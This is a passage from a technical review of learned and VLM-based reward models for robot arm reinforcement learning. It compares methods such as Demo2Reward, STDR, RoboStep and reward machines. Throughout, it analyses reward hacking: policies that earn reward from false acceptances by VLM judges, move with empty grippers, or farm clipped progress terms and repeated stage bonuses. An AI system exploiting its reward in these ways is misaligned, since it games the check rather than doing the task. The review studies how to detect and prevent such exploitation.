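Suppose, with invented numbers, that $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$ and $a = 0.6$. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time earns an average of 0.135 per episode, while the deceptive behaviour earns 0.6. Genuine attempts don't earn as much until they succeed about 65% of the time. The reward model could still look excellent in a test. If the deceptive behaviour appears in one recorded video out of 200, accepting 60% of those videos lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but after training the behaviour could appear in every episode.

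Missed successes do less harm than accepted failures. If the model never accepts a failure, the average reward is $pt$, and the policy that succeeds most often earns the most even if $t$ is small. Learning slows down because rewards are rarer, but it still goes in the right direction. This assumes that the model misses all kinds of success equally often. If it accepts only one way of placing a cup, the policy will learn to place it that way.

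The training data make false acceptances more likely. Lee and colleagues drew most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and took only successful episodes from it. A model trained only on such videos would have no examples of a robot closing its fingers on nothing and lifting an empty hand. Lee and colleagues created failures from the successes by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. With a changed instruction, for example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot.

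For the smaller of their two models, these additions reduced the average error on the full benchmark from 1.45 points to 0.85 on the five-point scale, but the benchmark contains many examples made the same way. On RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that includes successes and natural failures, the error was 0.81 with the artificial failures and 0.80 without them. Both versions had trained on other RoboArena recordings, so the artificial failures widened the range of situations the model could handle but did not improve its scoring of attempts by a familiar robot. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) included real failed attempts in a training set of a million episodes.

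Lee and colleagues then used their larger model to train a real arm, and compared it with a person's judgement and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. The figures are success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
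| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini wrongly gave 5 out of 5 to a drawer that was still closed and 2 out of 5 to one the robot had opened. It also gave full marks to an episode that ended with the monkey held in the air above the towel. Human evaluators made a similar error in 2017, although here a person could easily see that the toy was hovering. Lee and colleagues do not say whether the trained policy exploited Gemini's error, and a reward that confuses successes with failures can also fail simply because it gives too little guidance.

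### High scores and no nut on the peg

Gumbsch and colleagues recorded a clear case of exploitation in Meta-World's Assemble-Nut task, where an arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. They gave Qwen3-VL, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, the task description and the video so far, and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward at every step. Their learning algorithm starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations and can fall back on that policy's actions during reinforcement learning. Over five training runs, the VLM's reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

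The VLM often classified the task as successful when the arm had only picked up the nut. On clips from three successful demonstrations, it labeled as successful 5.3% of those that ended too early and 0.6% of those in which the nut was in place. At these rates, the arm would have earned more reward by leaving the task unfinished than by completing it, even without any special trick. Poor exploration is an unlikely explanation, because the same algorithm peaked at about 60 to 80% success on Meta-World tasks when it received true rewards at the end of each episode.

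Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts. It needs between 3 and 10 demonstrations, with a label for whether the task is complete at each moment. The method cuts every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at each successive step, so even three demonstrations yield a few hundred examples. A second VLM reads the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the first VLM judged wrongly, and writes a new instruction. The method keeps the new version only if it improves on the score

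$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

With this weighting, accepting all successes instead of none raises the score as much as removing one percentage point of false acceptances. An instruction that makes the VLM always answer no therefore scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01. With the original instruction for robomimic's PickPlace-Can, the VLM accepted every success but also 26.1% of unfinished clips, so that instruction scores only 0.75. A search that reaches an always-no instruction seldom moves on from it, so Gumbsch and colleagues run ten searches of 100 rounds each and keep the best result.

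| Task | Finished clips accepted, before | After | Unfinished clips accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The gains differed by task. On Stick-Pull, the VLM had rejected every clip, so the agent would never have received a reward, and the search fixed that. On NutAssembly-Square, the search removed the few false acceptances, but afterward the VLM accepted only one in 15 clips showing the finished task.

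Most of the new instructions add detail, such as the one for Assemble-Nut, which requires the nut to sit fully on the peg with no visible gap. Others describe the scene incorrectly but suit the VLM, such as one that calls a blue stick red. When Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the search for a box-closing task, both new instructions required the gripper to have lifted the box off the table, which is not part of the task. Policies trained with the different instructions still reached similar success rates.

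In the main experiments, the VLM gave one reward at the end of each episode, which takes less compute and stops an agent from collecting a false acceptance at every step. On four Meta-World tasks, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% over the original instruction. On one of them, Coffee-Push, where the arm slides a mug under a coffee machine, it did nearly as well as training with true rewards. Rewards from RoboReward and RoboCLIP produced no meaningful success. Demo2Reward also beat the original instruction on both robomimic tasks. The original instruction did worst on PickPlace-Can, the task with the highest false acceptance rate. Using a VLM four times the size, asking the VLM for written reasons, or showing it the whole video did not help and sometimes made results worse.

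They also trained a real Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20% higher with the improved instruction than with the original, and about equal to its success rate when trained with true rewards. But the true reward in this experiment is loose, because it checks only whether the gripper is within a few centimetres of the right position and ignores the lid. The improved instruction requires the gripper to have let go. An arm can pass the position check while still holding the lid, so high success by that measure does not show that the robot met the instruction.

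The search uses only successful demonstrations, and its examples of failure are the moments before each success. A perfect score on those clips shows that the VLM no longer marks a task complete too early, but not how it would score an arm that blocks the camera or moves the wrong object, the failure that *CriticHack* measured. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instruction may fit a few demonstrations too closely and stop working if the camera or lighting changes.

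### Different wording and unfamiliar failures

Demo2Reward works because a VLM's judgment depends heavily on how the instruction is phrased, but this sensitivity is a weakness when nobody has tuned the wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 real-robot episodes and 21,673 paraphrases of the episodes' instructions, all checked to have the same meaning as the originals. Rewording an instruction could change the judgment of the same video from failure to success. Scores shifted more when the wording differed more, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. Models trained specifically to score robot videos were much more stable.

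An agent can't directly exploit the reward's sensitivity to wording, since the instruction usually stays the same throughout training. But two teams that describe the same task in different words may be training their robots on quite different rewards, so one might report reward hacking and the other none.

The agent controls which situations the camera records. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prepares a progress model for failures by editing images from successful episodes. Some edits replace the target or show the robot handling the wrong object, closing its gripper on nothing, or failing to let go. Others only change the background, recolour an irrelevant object, or hide part of the scene, so that the model learns to ignore such differences.

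The model's training labels separate these cases by sign. A normal state 40% of the way through a task has a value of 0.4, and so does the same state with a different background. If the gripper has closed on nothing at that point, the value is −0.4. The model compares two states and predicts the change in value as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Recovering from −0.4 to 0.4 covers 0.8 of the 1.4 between −0.4 and the goal value of 1, or 57%.

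A failure late in the task therefore has a lower value than an early one. If the robot received this value as its reward, it might learn not to attempt the last stages. Xu and colleagues instead use the value as the potential in potential-based shaping, and add the resulting shaping term to the true reward for success. With a final potential of zero, errors in the model can't make failing the best policy. This protects against exploitation better than accuracy alone does, but it needs a trustworthy success signal, which a robot judged only from camera images doesn't have.

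Xu and colleagues tested the edited failures and a second addition, which shows the model earlier images from the same episode. They trained policies on three simulated tasks from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, and on a real task in which an arm fits a block onto pegs four times in a row.

| Reward | RoboTwin, average success | Real insertions, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| True success signal only | 85.8% | 48 |
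| With a plain progress model | 72.2% | 46 |
| With earlier images | 75.1% | 67 |
| With edited failures | 80.6% | 50 |
| With both | 86.8% | 71 |

Edited failures helped more in simulation, and earlier images helped more on the real robot. The second result makes sense because the scene looks much the same after the first insertion as after the third, so a single image can't show how far the robot has got. The top row had more training than the others, with 1,000 rounds instead of 300 in simulation and 300 episodes instead of 200 on the real arm. Without a run of equal length on the success signal alone, we can't tell whether the plain progress model sped up or slowed learning.

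The edits also cover only the failures that the researchers thought of. If an agent finds another kind, the model's input is again unlike its training data. Another method, STDR, addresses this problem by checking for such states.

### What accuracy on recorded videos can show

Lee and colleagues saved versions of their reward model at different points in training, measured each version's error on unseen videos, and trained policies with them on three robomimic tasks. The more accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that a test on recorded videos is a useful guide to how well a model will work as a reward.

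Their measure of error treats overrating and underrating alike, though. On a test of 50 perfect episodes that deserve a 5 and 50 failures that deserve a 1, a model that gives every perfect episode a 4 and every failure a 1 would have an average error of 0.5. A second model that gives five of the failures a 5 and scores everything else correctly would have an average error of only 0.2, but a policy could get the top score from it by learning to reproduce those five failures. The first model would still score every success above every failure. The false acceptance rate is therefore worth reporting separately, as RoboStep does for progress models.

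A reward model that scores well on one set of videos may also do less well on another. RoboReward's larger model ranked first of 22 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark and worked well on their real arm, but Gumbsch and colleagues' policies learned almost nothing from its rewards in Meta-World. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that a model trained on real-robot videos may not transfer well to simulated ones. Wu and colleagues tested several progress models on ManiSkill tasks, starting with a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, success was 53.4% with RoboReward, 57.4% with Robometer and 58.9% with their own model, compared with 60.7% with the simulator's reward. The ManiSkill differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another run could change the order.

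In mid-2026, general-purpose models were still unreliable at judging whether a task was complete. On 60 episodes, Xu and colleagues' model was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.5, the best of the five other models they tested. None of these episodes came from policies trained to fool the models, so even the higher figure doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to use in training. Zhang and colleagues also caution that an accurate progress model may be unsuitable for controlling a robot in real time, and that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully.

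A better test is to score the trained policy's own episodes and compare the scores with what actually happened, which is easy in simulation because the true state is available. Wu and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and checked them against the simulator on episodes from before and after reinforcement learning. For the progress model, the chance that it ranked a positive example above a negative one rose from 0.874 to 0.950. If the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors, agreement should have fallen. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy reaching advanced and successful states more often, and such states may be easier to score. The policy also trained for only 30 rounds and started out fairly competent, so it had less time and less reason to find a trick than an agent starting from nothing.

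On real robots, they optimized against their model even less. They collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them once, and trained a new policy to imitate the better ones. A policy trained this way can copy a mistake that the model overrates, but it can't search for new ones. They scored each attempt by the average of its three highest-rated frames, because the single highest rating is more likely to be an error.

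Choosing training attempts by their model's scores raised success on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer and from 8.3% to 88.3% for pulling a tissue from a box. With the unmodified Qwen3-VL's scores, success on the tissue task was even higher, at 95.0%, but success on the drawer task fell to 18.3%. A poor choice of examples can therefore make a policy much worse even when the robot isn't trained to maximize the model's score.

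## Rewards that track which stage the robot has reached

An open gripper beside a cube at its goal may be about to grasp the cube, or it may have just released it. A progress model given only an image of this scene can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't determine how far the task has advanced. A designer can avoid this problem by tracking the current stage separately and rewarding the arm only for that stage. The reward then depends on the narrower question of whether the current stage is complete, but a wrong answer affects every later stage too.

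### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping this record in a reward machine. This is a finite-state machine, meaning a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them, and each state selects a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a cleaner definition with five parts:

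$$\langle U,\; u_0,\; F,\; \delta_u,\; \delta_r \rangle.$$

$U$ is the set of machine states, $u_0$ is the starting state, and $F$ is the set of states that end the task. The rule $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward function for each machine state. The labelling function, which is separate code, detects the events.

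Here is a reward machine for an arm that has to carry a cube to a goal and leave it there:

| Machine state | What earns reward | Event that moves the machine forward | Event that moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Bringing the gripper closer to the cube | The cube is between the fingers: go to Grasp | None |
| Grasp | Closing the fingers | The fingers hold the cube: go to Move | The cube is no longer between the fingers: go to Reach |
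| Move | Bringing the cube closer to the goal | The cube is at the goal: go to Release | The arm drops the cube: go to Reach |
| Release | Opening the fingers, and a final 1 for finishing | The cube rests at the goal and the gripper is open: end | The cube leaves the goal: go to Reach |

In the Release state, the arm no longer gets any reward for holding the cube, so it loses nothing by letting go. This removes the gap in rewards that kept Popov and colleagues' arm from stacking its brick.

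The policy needs the machine's state as input, along with its observation of the scene. Otherwise a gripper around the cube would earn reward for closing its fingers in one stage and for opening them in another, even though the policy's input was the same in both. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that adding the machine's state to the input makes the task an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, to which any standard algorithm can be applied. A reward machine can describe sequences, loops, alternatives and safety rules, but it can't count without limit because it has a fixed number of states.

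The algorithm can also learn more from each movement by working out what the reward and next machine state would have been in each of the other machine states, and storing those records too. For example, opening the fingers during the Grasp stage wastes a step, but the record of that movement can help the arm learn the Release stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on gridworlds, a box of moving balls and a simulated running robot, but not on an arm. When the runner had to shuttle between two points, it completed an average of nine laps per episode with the extra records. The standard algorithm, DDPG, was no better than random after 30 million steps.

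Another version learned a separate policy for each move between machine states and rewarded that policy for making the move as soon as possible. The runner completed only about six laps because it reached each turning point at full speed and overshot. An arm that learns only to grasp quickly could similarly choose a grip that is useless for placing. Selecting one reward at a time is therefore safe only if the algorithm still counts the rewards the arm can earn in later stages.

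### Learning the reward for each stage

Someone still has to write the reward for each machine state. In *DrS*, the designer writes only a yes-or-no test for each stage, and a classifier for stage $k$ learns to separate attempts that got past that stage from attempts that didn't. The reward for a state $s$ in stage $k$ is

$$R(s) = k + \alpha \tanh\big(f_k(s)\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's output and $\alpha$ is 1/3. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $\alpha$ below 1/2 guarantees that every state in a later stage pays more than every state in an earlier one. For opening a cabinet door, two yes-or-no tests replaced more than 100 lines of hand-written reward code.

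The classifiers train on the agent's own attempts. If the agent finds a pose that looks like progress but doesn't advance the task, that attempt becomes a training example of failure. A competing reward, learned only from recorded demonstrations, had no such correction, and no policy trained on it succeeded. *DrS* attributes this to agents exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

The researchers then trained new policies on the finished rewards, using objects that the classifiers had never seen: 1,600 objects to pick and place, 50 taps to turn and six cabinet doors to open. The policies did better than with a reward of plain $k$ on all three tasks, and about as well as with hand-written rewards on the first two. For picking and placing, a reward learned with three stages worked best. New policies learned more slowly with two stages, and failed to learn from a reward that treated the whole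 task as one stage. The exact definition of a stage mattered less. Counting an object as placed within 10 cm of the goal instead of 2.5 cm made little difference, because the final success check stayed the same.

The cabinet task also had a loose success check. The researchers left out single-door cabinets because the robot can open them by kicking the side of the door, which it readily learns to do from a sparse reward.

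Other methods infer the stage from images. VICtoR (2024) trains on videos of short single motions and scores a long task with a stage detector and a separate estimate of progress within each motion. SARM (2026) also predicts the stage and the progress within it, then combines them into one score for the whole task. Its tests include folding T-shirts and unloading dishes from a rack. ARM-FM (2026) has foundation models write explicit reward machines, and its manipulation tests cover five Meta-World tasks. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) says that ARM-FM's stage changes in manipulation depend on facts that only a simulator can supply, and that its rewards have to be adjusted by hand.

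### Checking the grasp before the stage advances

A stage detector that works from images can be wrong in the same ways as a progress model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, add two safeguards to theirs. Their method, STDR, starts with 30 expert videos of a task. A vision-language model divides the videos into $K$ stages, and two smaller networks learn from the result. One predicts the current stage, numbered from 0, from the last few frames. The other estimates the progress $p$ within that stage, from 0 to 1. Until the task succeeds, the reward at each step is

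$$R = \frac{k + p}{K},$$

and on success it is 1.

One safeguard applies to tasks that need a grasp, where another small network must classify the grip as stable from the image before the stage can advance from grasping to moving. The other safeguard lowers the reward in unfamiliar scenes. STDR sets the stage back to 0 if an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those in its training data, rebuilds the recent frames badly. It also measures how far the scene is from the expert videos. As that distance grows, STDR relies more on the progress label of the most similar expert frame, and beyond a fixed distance it sets $p$ to 0.

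Yang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight Meta-World tasks, three from ManiSkill and three from Franka Kitchen. STDR did better on all 14 than VIP and LIV, two methods that reward similarity to a goal image, and it matched or beat hand-written dense rewards on several. Most of these results are learning curves, but the ManiSkill results have exact success rates, measured on the best saved version of each policy:

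| Reward | PullCube | PushCube | PickCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| LIV | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Hand-written dense | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

PickCube is the only one of the three tasks that requires a grasp, and the only one where STDR falls well short of the hand-written reward. The grasp check therefore doesn't fully replace the simulator's contact information.

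The check does help, however. When Yang and colleagues removed it on Meta-World's Pick-Place and Coffee-Push, the stage advanced before the arm had a secure grip, and the arm often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. It earned the reward for moving without completing the grasp, a case of reward hacking through a false acceptance.

There is no comparable test of the safeguard for unfamiliar scenes. The other two ablations covered only two tasks, opening a window and pressing a button. Removing the progress estimate made learning slower and more erratic, and removing the stages lowered the final success rate. On recordings from a real arm, STDR gave low rewards to failures such as a dropped object, but the recordings did not come from policies trained against the reward. The safeguard could also hold back a policy that finds a good method the experts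 never used, because it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar success from an unfamiliar failure until the task is complete.

### Generated stages and a model that confirms them

RoboStep combines a reward machine with generated code and a visual check. Before training, GPT-5.5 receives the task description and a list of the simulator variables it may use. It divides the task into ordered stages. For each stage, it writes a progress function, a bonus and a description of what completion looks like. During training, a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compares camera images with the description and outputs success, failure or unknown, and the stage advances only on success.

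With $z$ as the current stage, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = s_z\,\text{clip}\big(\gamma_z\,\phi_z(o_t) - \phi_z(o_{t-1})\big) + M_z(o_t) + b_z e_t + P_t.$$

The first term rewards an increase in the stage's progress function $\phi_z$ from one observation to the next. The factor $s_z$ scales this change, and the clip limits its size. $M_z$ rewards the arm for maintaining necessary conditions, such as a grasp. The bonus $b_z$ is added only at the step where the stage advances, when $e_t$ is 1, and $P_t$ contains safety terms that apply in every stage. The policy also receives the stage number as input.

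GPT-5.5 wrote four stages for inserting a peg into a hole: reach the peg (bonus 0.20), grasp it (0.47), align it with the hole (0.73) and insert it (1.00). A programmed condition, based on simulator state, must hold for two steps in a row before Qwen checks whether the stage is complete.

These conditions can be loose. When a simulated cup has to carry water to a target, the original condition for the first stage is that

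$$0.8\,m\rho + 0.2\,\rho \ge 0.35,$$

where $m$ is how far the cup has travelled, from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ is the share of water still in it. A cup that completes the journey with 35% of its water passes. At the target, the condition for the second stage accepts a cup that has lost a quarter of its water. A later version of the reward rejects major spills.

### Results on 75 tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared RoboStep with other rewards on 50 Meta-World tasks, 19 from ManiSkill and six from SoftGym. Within each task, every reward used the same learning algorithm, PPO, with the same settings and training budget. The competing progress models included RoboReward, Robometer and Wu and colleagues' Large Reward Models. The figures are percentages, and the last column averages over all 75 tasks:

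| Reward | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | About 81.8 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 67.0 |
| RoboStep, programmed checks | 68.3 | 42.6 | 31.2 | 58.8 |
| RoboStep, VLM checks | 53.5 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 49.0 |
| Bonus for each completed stage only | 16.5 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Final success only | 7.5 | 3.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| Five progress models | 5.1 to 16.3 | 0.7 to 5.9 | 6.1 to 22.8 | 4.4 to 11.8 |

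Meta-World supplies two-thirds of the tasks, so its results largely determine the average. RoboStep did much worse than the benchmark's own rewards on Meta-World but better than them on ManiSkill. The SoftGym figures aren't strictly success rates, because SoftGym scores performance on a continuous scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that VLM checks are most useful for cloth and liquids, where completion is hard to define by distances and positions. In the SoftGym column, VLM checks scored 38.3% and programmed ones 31.2%, which supports this. But a reward for final success alone scored 37.2%, so tracking stages added very little there. Precise tasks such as insertion were among the hardest for RoboStep, which scored 28.3% with programmed checks and 16.5% with VLM checks, compared with 42.5% for the benchmarks' own rewards.

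Few of these 75 tasks have enough dependent stages to count as long. They average about 3.5 stages, and only 17 have five or more.

### One active stage or every term at once

To find out whether the stage record itself helps, Zhang and colleagues took the generated reward terms for 18 of the tasks and trained policies in two ways. One reward used only the terms for the current stage. The other added up the terms for every stage at all times. They trained each version with and without the stage number in the policy's input:

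| Reward terms | Stage number | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current stage only | Supplied | 92.2% | 62.0% | 49.1% | 67.8% |
| All stages at once | Supplied | 62.9% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 42.8% |
| Current stage only | Withheld | 46.4% | 44.4% | 49.8% | 46.9% |
| All stages at once | Withheld | 53.0% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 40.2% |

When the stage number was supplied, rewarding one stage at a time raised the average by 25 percentage points compared with keeping every reward term active. Some of this gain may come from the bonuses, which the version with every term active also left out.

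On Meta-World, hiding the stage number from the policy reversed the order, so the sum of every term did better than the current-stage reward. The theory of reward machines would suggest this result, because the current-stage reward changes with the stage, and without the number the policy and value function have no reliable signal of the change. The sum is a worse guide, but its reward function stays the same throughout the episode. On ManiSkill, the current-stage reward still did better without the number, perhaps because the simulator state there often reveals the stage, for example by including whether the gripper is holding the object.

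Giving the value function the stage number helps even when the policy doesn't get it. On five ManiSkill tasks, success was 67.2% when only the value function received the stage number and 58.7% when neither network did. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies in reconstructions of four real scenes and tested them on a real arm, with Qwen updating the stage. The policies succeeded in 30 of 120 attempts with the stage number and in 20 of 120 without it. The difference is modest, but success was higher with the stage number on all four tasks.

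### How fair the comparison with progress models is

RoboStep's progress functions read the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal from the simulator, while the progress models have to infer distances from images alone. The gap between 49.0% and 11.8% could therefore arise because a VLM is better at confirming stages than at scoring progress, because exact measurements make a better reward than images, or both.

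RoboStep's control experiments suggest that the measurements account for much of the gap. A bonus for each completed stage, with no guidance inside the stages, averaged 11.8%, the same as the best progress model. Policies trained with every generated term active at once, and no stage information, averaged 40.2% on the smaller set of 18 tasks, far better than any progress model on the full set. A fairer test would give a progress model the same simulator-based terms, or restrict RoboStep's terms to what a camera can measure.

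In the main comparison, the programmed condition also helps the VLM decide when a stage is complete. The VLM is queried only after that condition has held for the required number of steps, so it can block a stage change but never start one. Zhang and colleagues tested the VLM without this help by querying it at fixed intervals on the same 18 tasks. Even with the best interval for each benchmark, success was 31.4% on Meta-World, 43.7% on ManiSkill and 28.6% on SoftGym. The average was 34.5%, below the 40.2% from adding up every reward term and ignoring the stages. The VLM's unaided checks beat that simple sum only on ManiSkill.

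Two other differences favour RoboStep. GPT-5.5 could revise the stages and rewards for up to five rounds if a policy's success stayed below 50% on validation episodes. For the progress models, the researchers adjusted only settings such as how often to query the model. Some of RoboStep's ManiSkill rewards also include the benchmark's success signals, which its reward code is supposed to exclude. For example, the generated reward term for the last stage of stacking cubes is the simulator's success signal.

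The comparison shows that combining generated stages, exact measurements and a visual veto can teach many simulated tasks, while five current progress models seldom can under the same training settings. It is much weaker evidence that confirming stages is the better use of a VLM when only cameras are available.

### Why a false acceptance costs more than a false rejection

A stage check can advance the stage too early or fail to advance it when it should. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each mistake on three Meta-World tasks by replacing the VLM with an artificial checker that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong one at a chosen rate. It ran whenever the programmed condition suggested that a stage was complete, and also every 64 steps. With no errors, the policies succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 21.8% when the checker wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished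 stages, and to 66.0% when it wrongly rejected 30% of finished ones.

Repeated checks explain much of the difference. If the checker wrongly rejects a finished stage with probability $\beta$, and the arm keeps the stage complete, the chance that it is still waiting after $n$ checks is $\beta^n$. At 30%, that is less than 3% after three checks. If the checker wrongly accepts an unfinished stage with probability $\alpha$, the chance that it has advanced the stage too early after $n$ checks is

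$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n.$$

With a false acceptance rate of 30%, the chance of a premature advance is 66% after three checks. It is still 40% after ten checks if the rate is only 5%.

A premature advance also does more harm than a false rejection. The arm receives an unearned bonus and, because the stage can't move back during training, gets rewards for a stage it isn't ready for until the episode ends. For example, it may be rewarded for aligning a peg it hasn't grasped. A false rejection only delays the advance, and the correct reward stays active in the meantime.

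This may be why frequent VLM queries did worse on Meta-World, where success was 12.7% with a query every 16 steps and 31.4% with one every 128. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation but note that they didn't label the individual errors in that experiment. Query frequency had almost no effect on SoftGym, and the middle setting worked best on ManiSkill.

The artificial checker made its mistakes at random, so the arm couldn't learn which scenes would fool it. A real VLM tends to make the same mistake in similar scenes, which a policy could learn to reproduce. On the other hand, some real mistakes may be nearly harmless, such as accepting a stage one step before it is complete. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of five real models on two of the tasks, and trained policies with each:

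| Checker | Sweeping: false acceptance | Policy success | Lever: false acceptance | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.5% | 0% | 81.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.0% | 44% | 55.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5% | 26% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.5% | 58% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% | 0% | 61.5% | 0% |

Every model accepted a large share of unfinished stages, including Qwen3.5-9B, the checker in the main comparison. That again suggests that much of the result in that comparison came from the programmed conditions. But the false acceptance rate didn't predict which policy would do best. On the sweeping task, the model with the most false acceptances produced the most successful policy. Each success rate comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of this. The artificial test shows that random false acceptances are very harmful, but a model's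 overall rate isn't enough to decide which checker to use.

### Ten transfers in a row

A stage record should be most useful on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this in one Meta-World scene, where an arm has to move the same object to up to ten different targets in a row, with no reset in between. Each transfer has three stages, so the longest task has 30. The policy succeeds only if it completes every stage in order, and programmed checks detect when each one is complete.

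Policies completed every transfer in at least 97% of episodes for chains of two to eight transfers, 94.0% for nine and 94.1% for ten. If the ten transfers were equally hard and independent, each would need to succeed about 99.4% of the time to reach 94.1%. A policy trained without the stage number, the bonuses or the switching of rewards completed a single transfer in all 256 test episodes and two transfers in none.

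That is a striking result for policies trained from scratch, but the ten transfers all use the same skill. They also depend only loosely on each other, because a slightly misplaced object is still easy to pick up for the next transfer, whereas in assembly a slightly misplaced part can make the next step impossible. The researchers trained a separate policy for each chain length and increased the training and the time limit in proportion to the number of transfers.

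Combining different kinds of movement made the task harder even when the number of stages stayed at nine. A chain of three transfers succeeded 99.2% of the time. Replacing one transfer with a push reduced this to 85.8%. Replacing a second transfer with moving the gripper through three points reduced it further to 73.3%, although that movement involves no object.

### Recovering from a setback

A robot arm may lose progress during a long task. Zhang and colleagues tested trained policies on four ManiSkill tasks by returning the object to the table or moving the target partway through an episode. The policies recovered in only 3 of 200 episodes when the stage number was left unchanged. For example, an arm kept trying to carry a cube that was back on the table.

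The researchers then used Qwen to compare the current image with one from before the disturbance and move the stage back if necessary. The same policies, with no further training, recovered in 152 of 200 episodes. They recovered in 153 when the correct stage came directly from the simulator. The policies already had the skills they needed, and only the stage number was wrong. Qwen chose exactly the right stage in 165 episodes, so an approximate correction was sometimes enough.

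### Whether an arm can farm the stage rewards

Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, because its terms cancel over an episode. RoboStep's progress term has the same basic form, a discounted new value minus the old one, but this guarantee doesn't hold for the full reward because of its other parts.

Clipping changes in progress can let a robot gain reward by repeatedly making progress and losing it. Suppose the reward limits each change to 0.1 in either direction and doesn't discount. An arm that raises its progress by 0.5 over five steps earns 0.5. If it then loses all that progress in one step, for instance by dropping the object, the clipped penalty is only 0.1. Each round therefore gains 0.4, when it would earn nothing without the clip. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle similarly gained reward with each lap. The actual limits in RoboStep depend on the benchmark or task,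 so the gain would vary.

Switching stages also leaves terms that don't cancel. If the arm spends $n$ steps in stage $i$, and the progress function uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, the unclipped terms for that stage add up to

$$\gamma^n \phi_i(\text{end}) - \phi_i(\text{start}).$$

The next stage then starts with a different progress function, and the reward does not account for the jump between them. An arm that enters the alignment stage with the peg badly placed, at a progress of 0.2, can still earn up to 0.8, while one that enters at 0.7 can earn only up to 0.3. The reward can therefore slightly favour a sloppy transition between stages. Because the stage only moves forward during training, the arm can collect this extra reward only once per stage.

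The term $M_z$, which rewards maintaining a condition such as a grasp, can accumulate at every step. If it is large compared with the next bonus, the arm can again get more reward by holding the object than by continuing the task.

In RoboStep's training, an arm cannot collect the same bonus repeatedly within an episode, because each stage can advance only once. The recovery experiment moved the stage back only after training had finished. If a designer allowed such moves during training and gave the bonuses again, an arm could repeat stages for extra reward. In a Meta-World task where the arm pushes an object with a stick, the four bonuses are 16, 70, 230 and 320. The third is for touching the object with the stick, and the fourth is for finishing the task. If losing contact moved the stage back, an arm that lost and regained contact twice would earn an extra 460, more than the bonus for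 finishing.

*DrS* and STDR allow the stage to fall and rise during training, but they reward the robot for being in a stage, not for entering it. Moving back and forth therefore earns less than staying in the higher stage, which gives the robot an incentive to stay there. Under STDR with four stages, an arm that stops 95% of the way through the last one earns 3.95/4, or about 0.99 per step, compared with 1 for success. If success ends the episode, stopping just short earns far more total reward than finishing.

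A designer can restore the guarantee by giving a potential to each combination of scene and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues automate a simpler version, in which the potential depends only on the machine's state. It sped up most of their methods in gridworlds but didn't help in their continuous tasks. Shaping can still give misleading rewards along the way without breaking the guarantee. In a task where an agent has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations, the shaping adds 0.9 or 1.0 when the agent breaks one, because that ends the task and every ending must have the same potential. This can't make breaking decorations the best policy, because an agent that waits collects the same total from the shaping over time.

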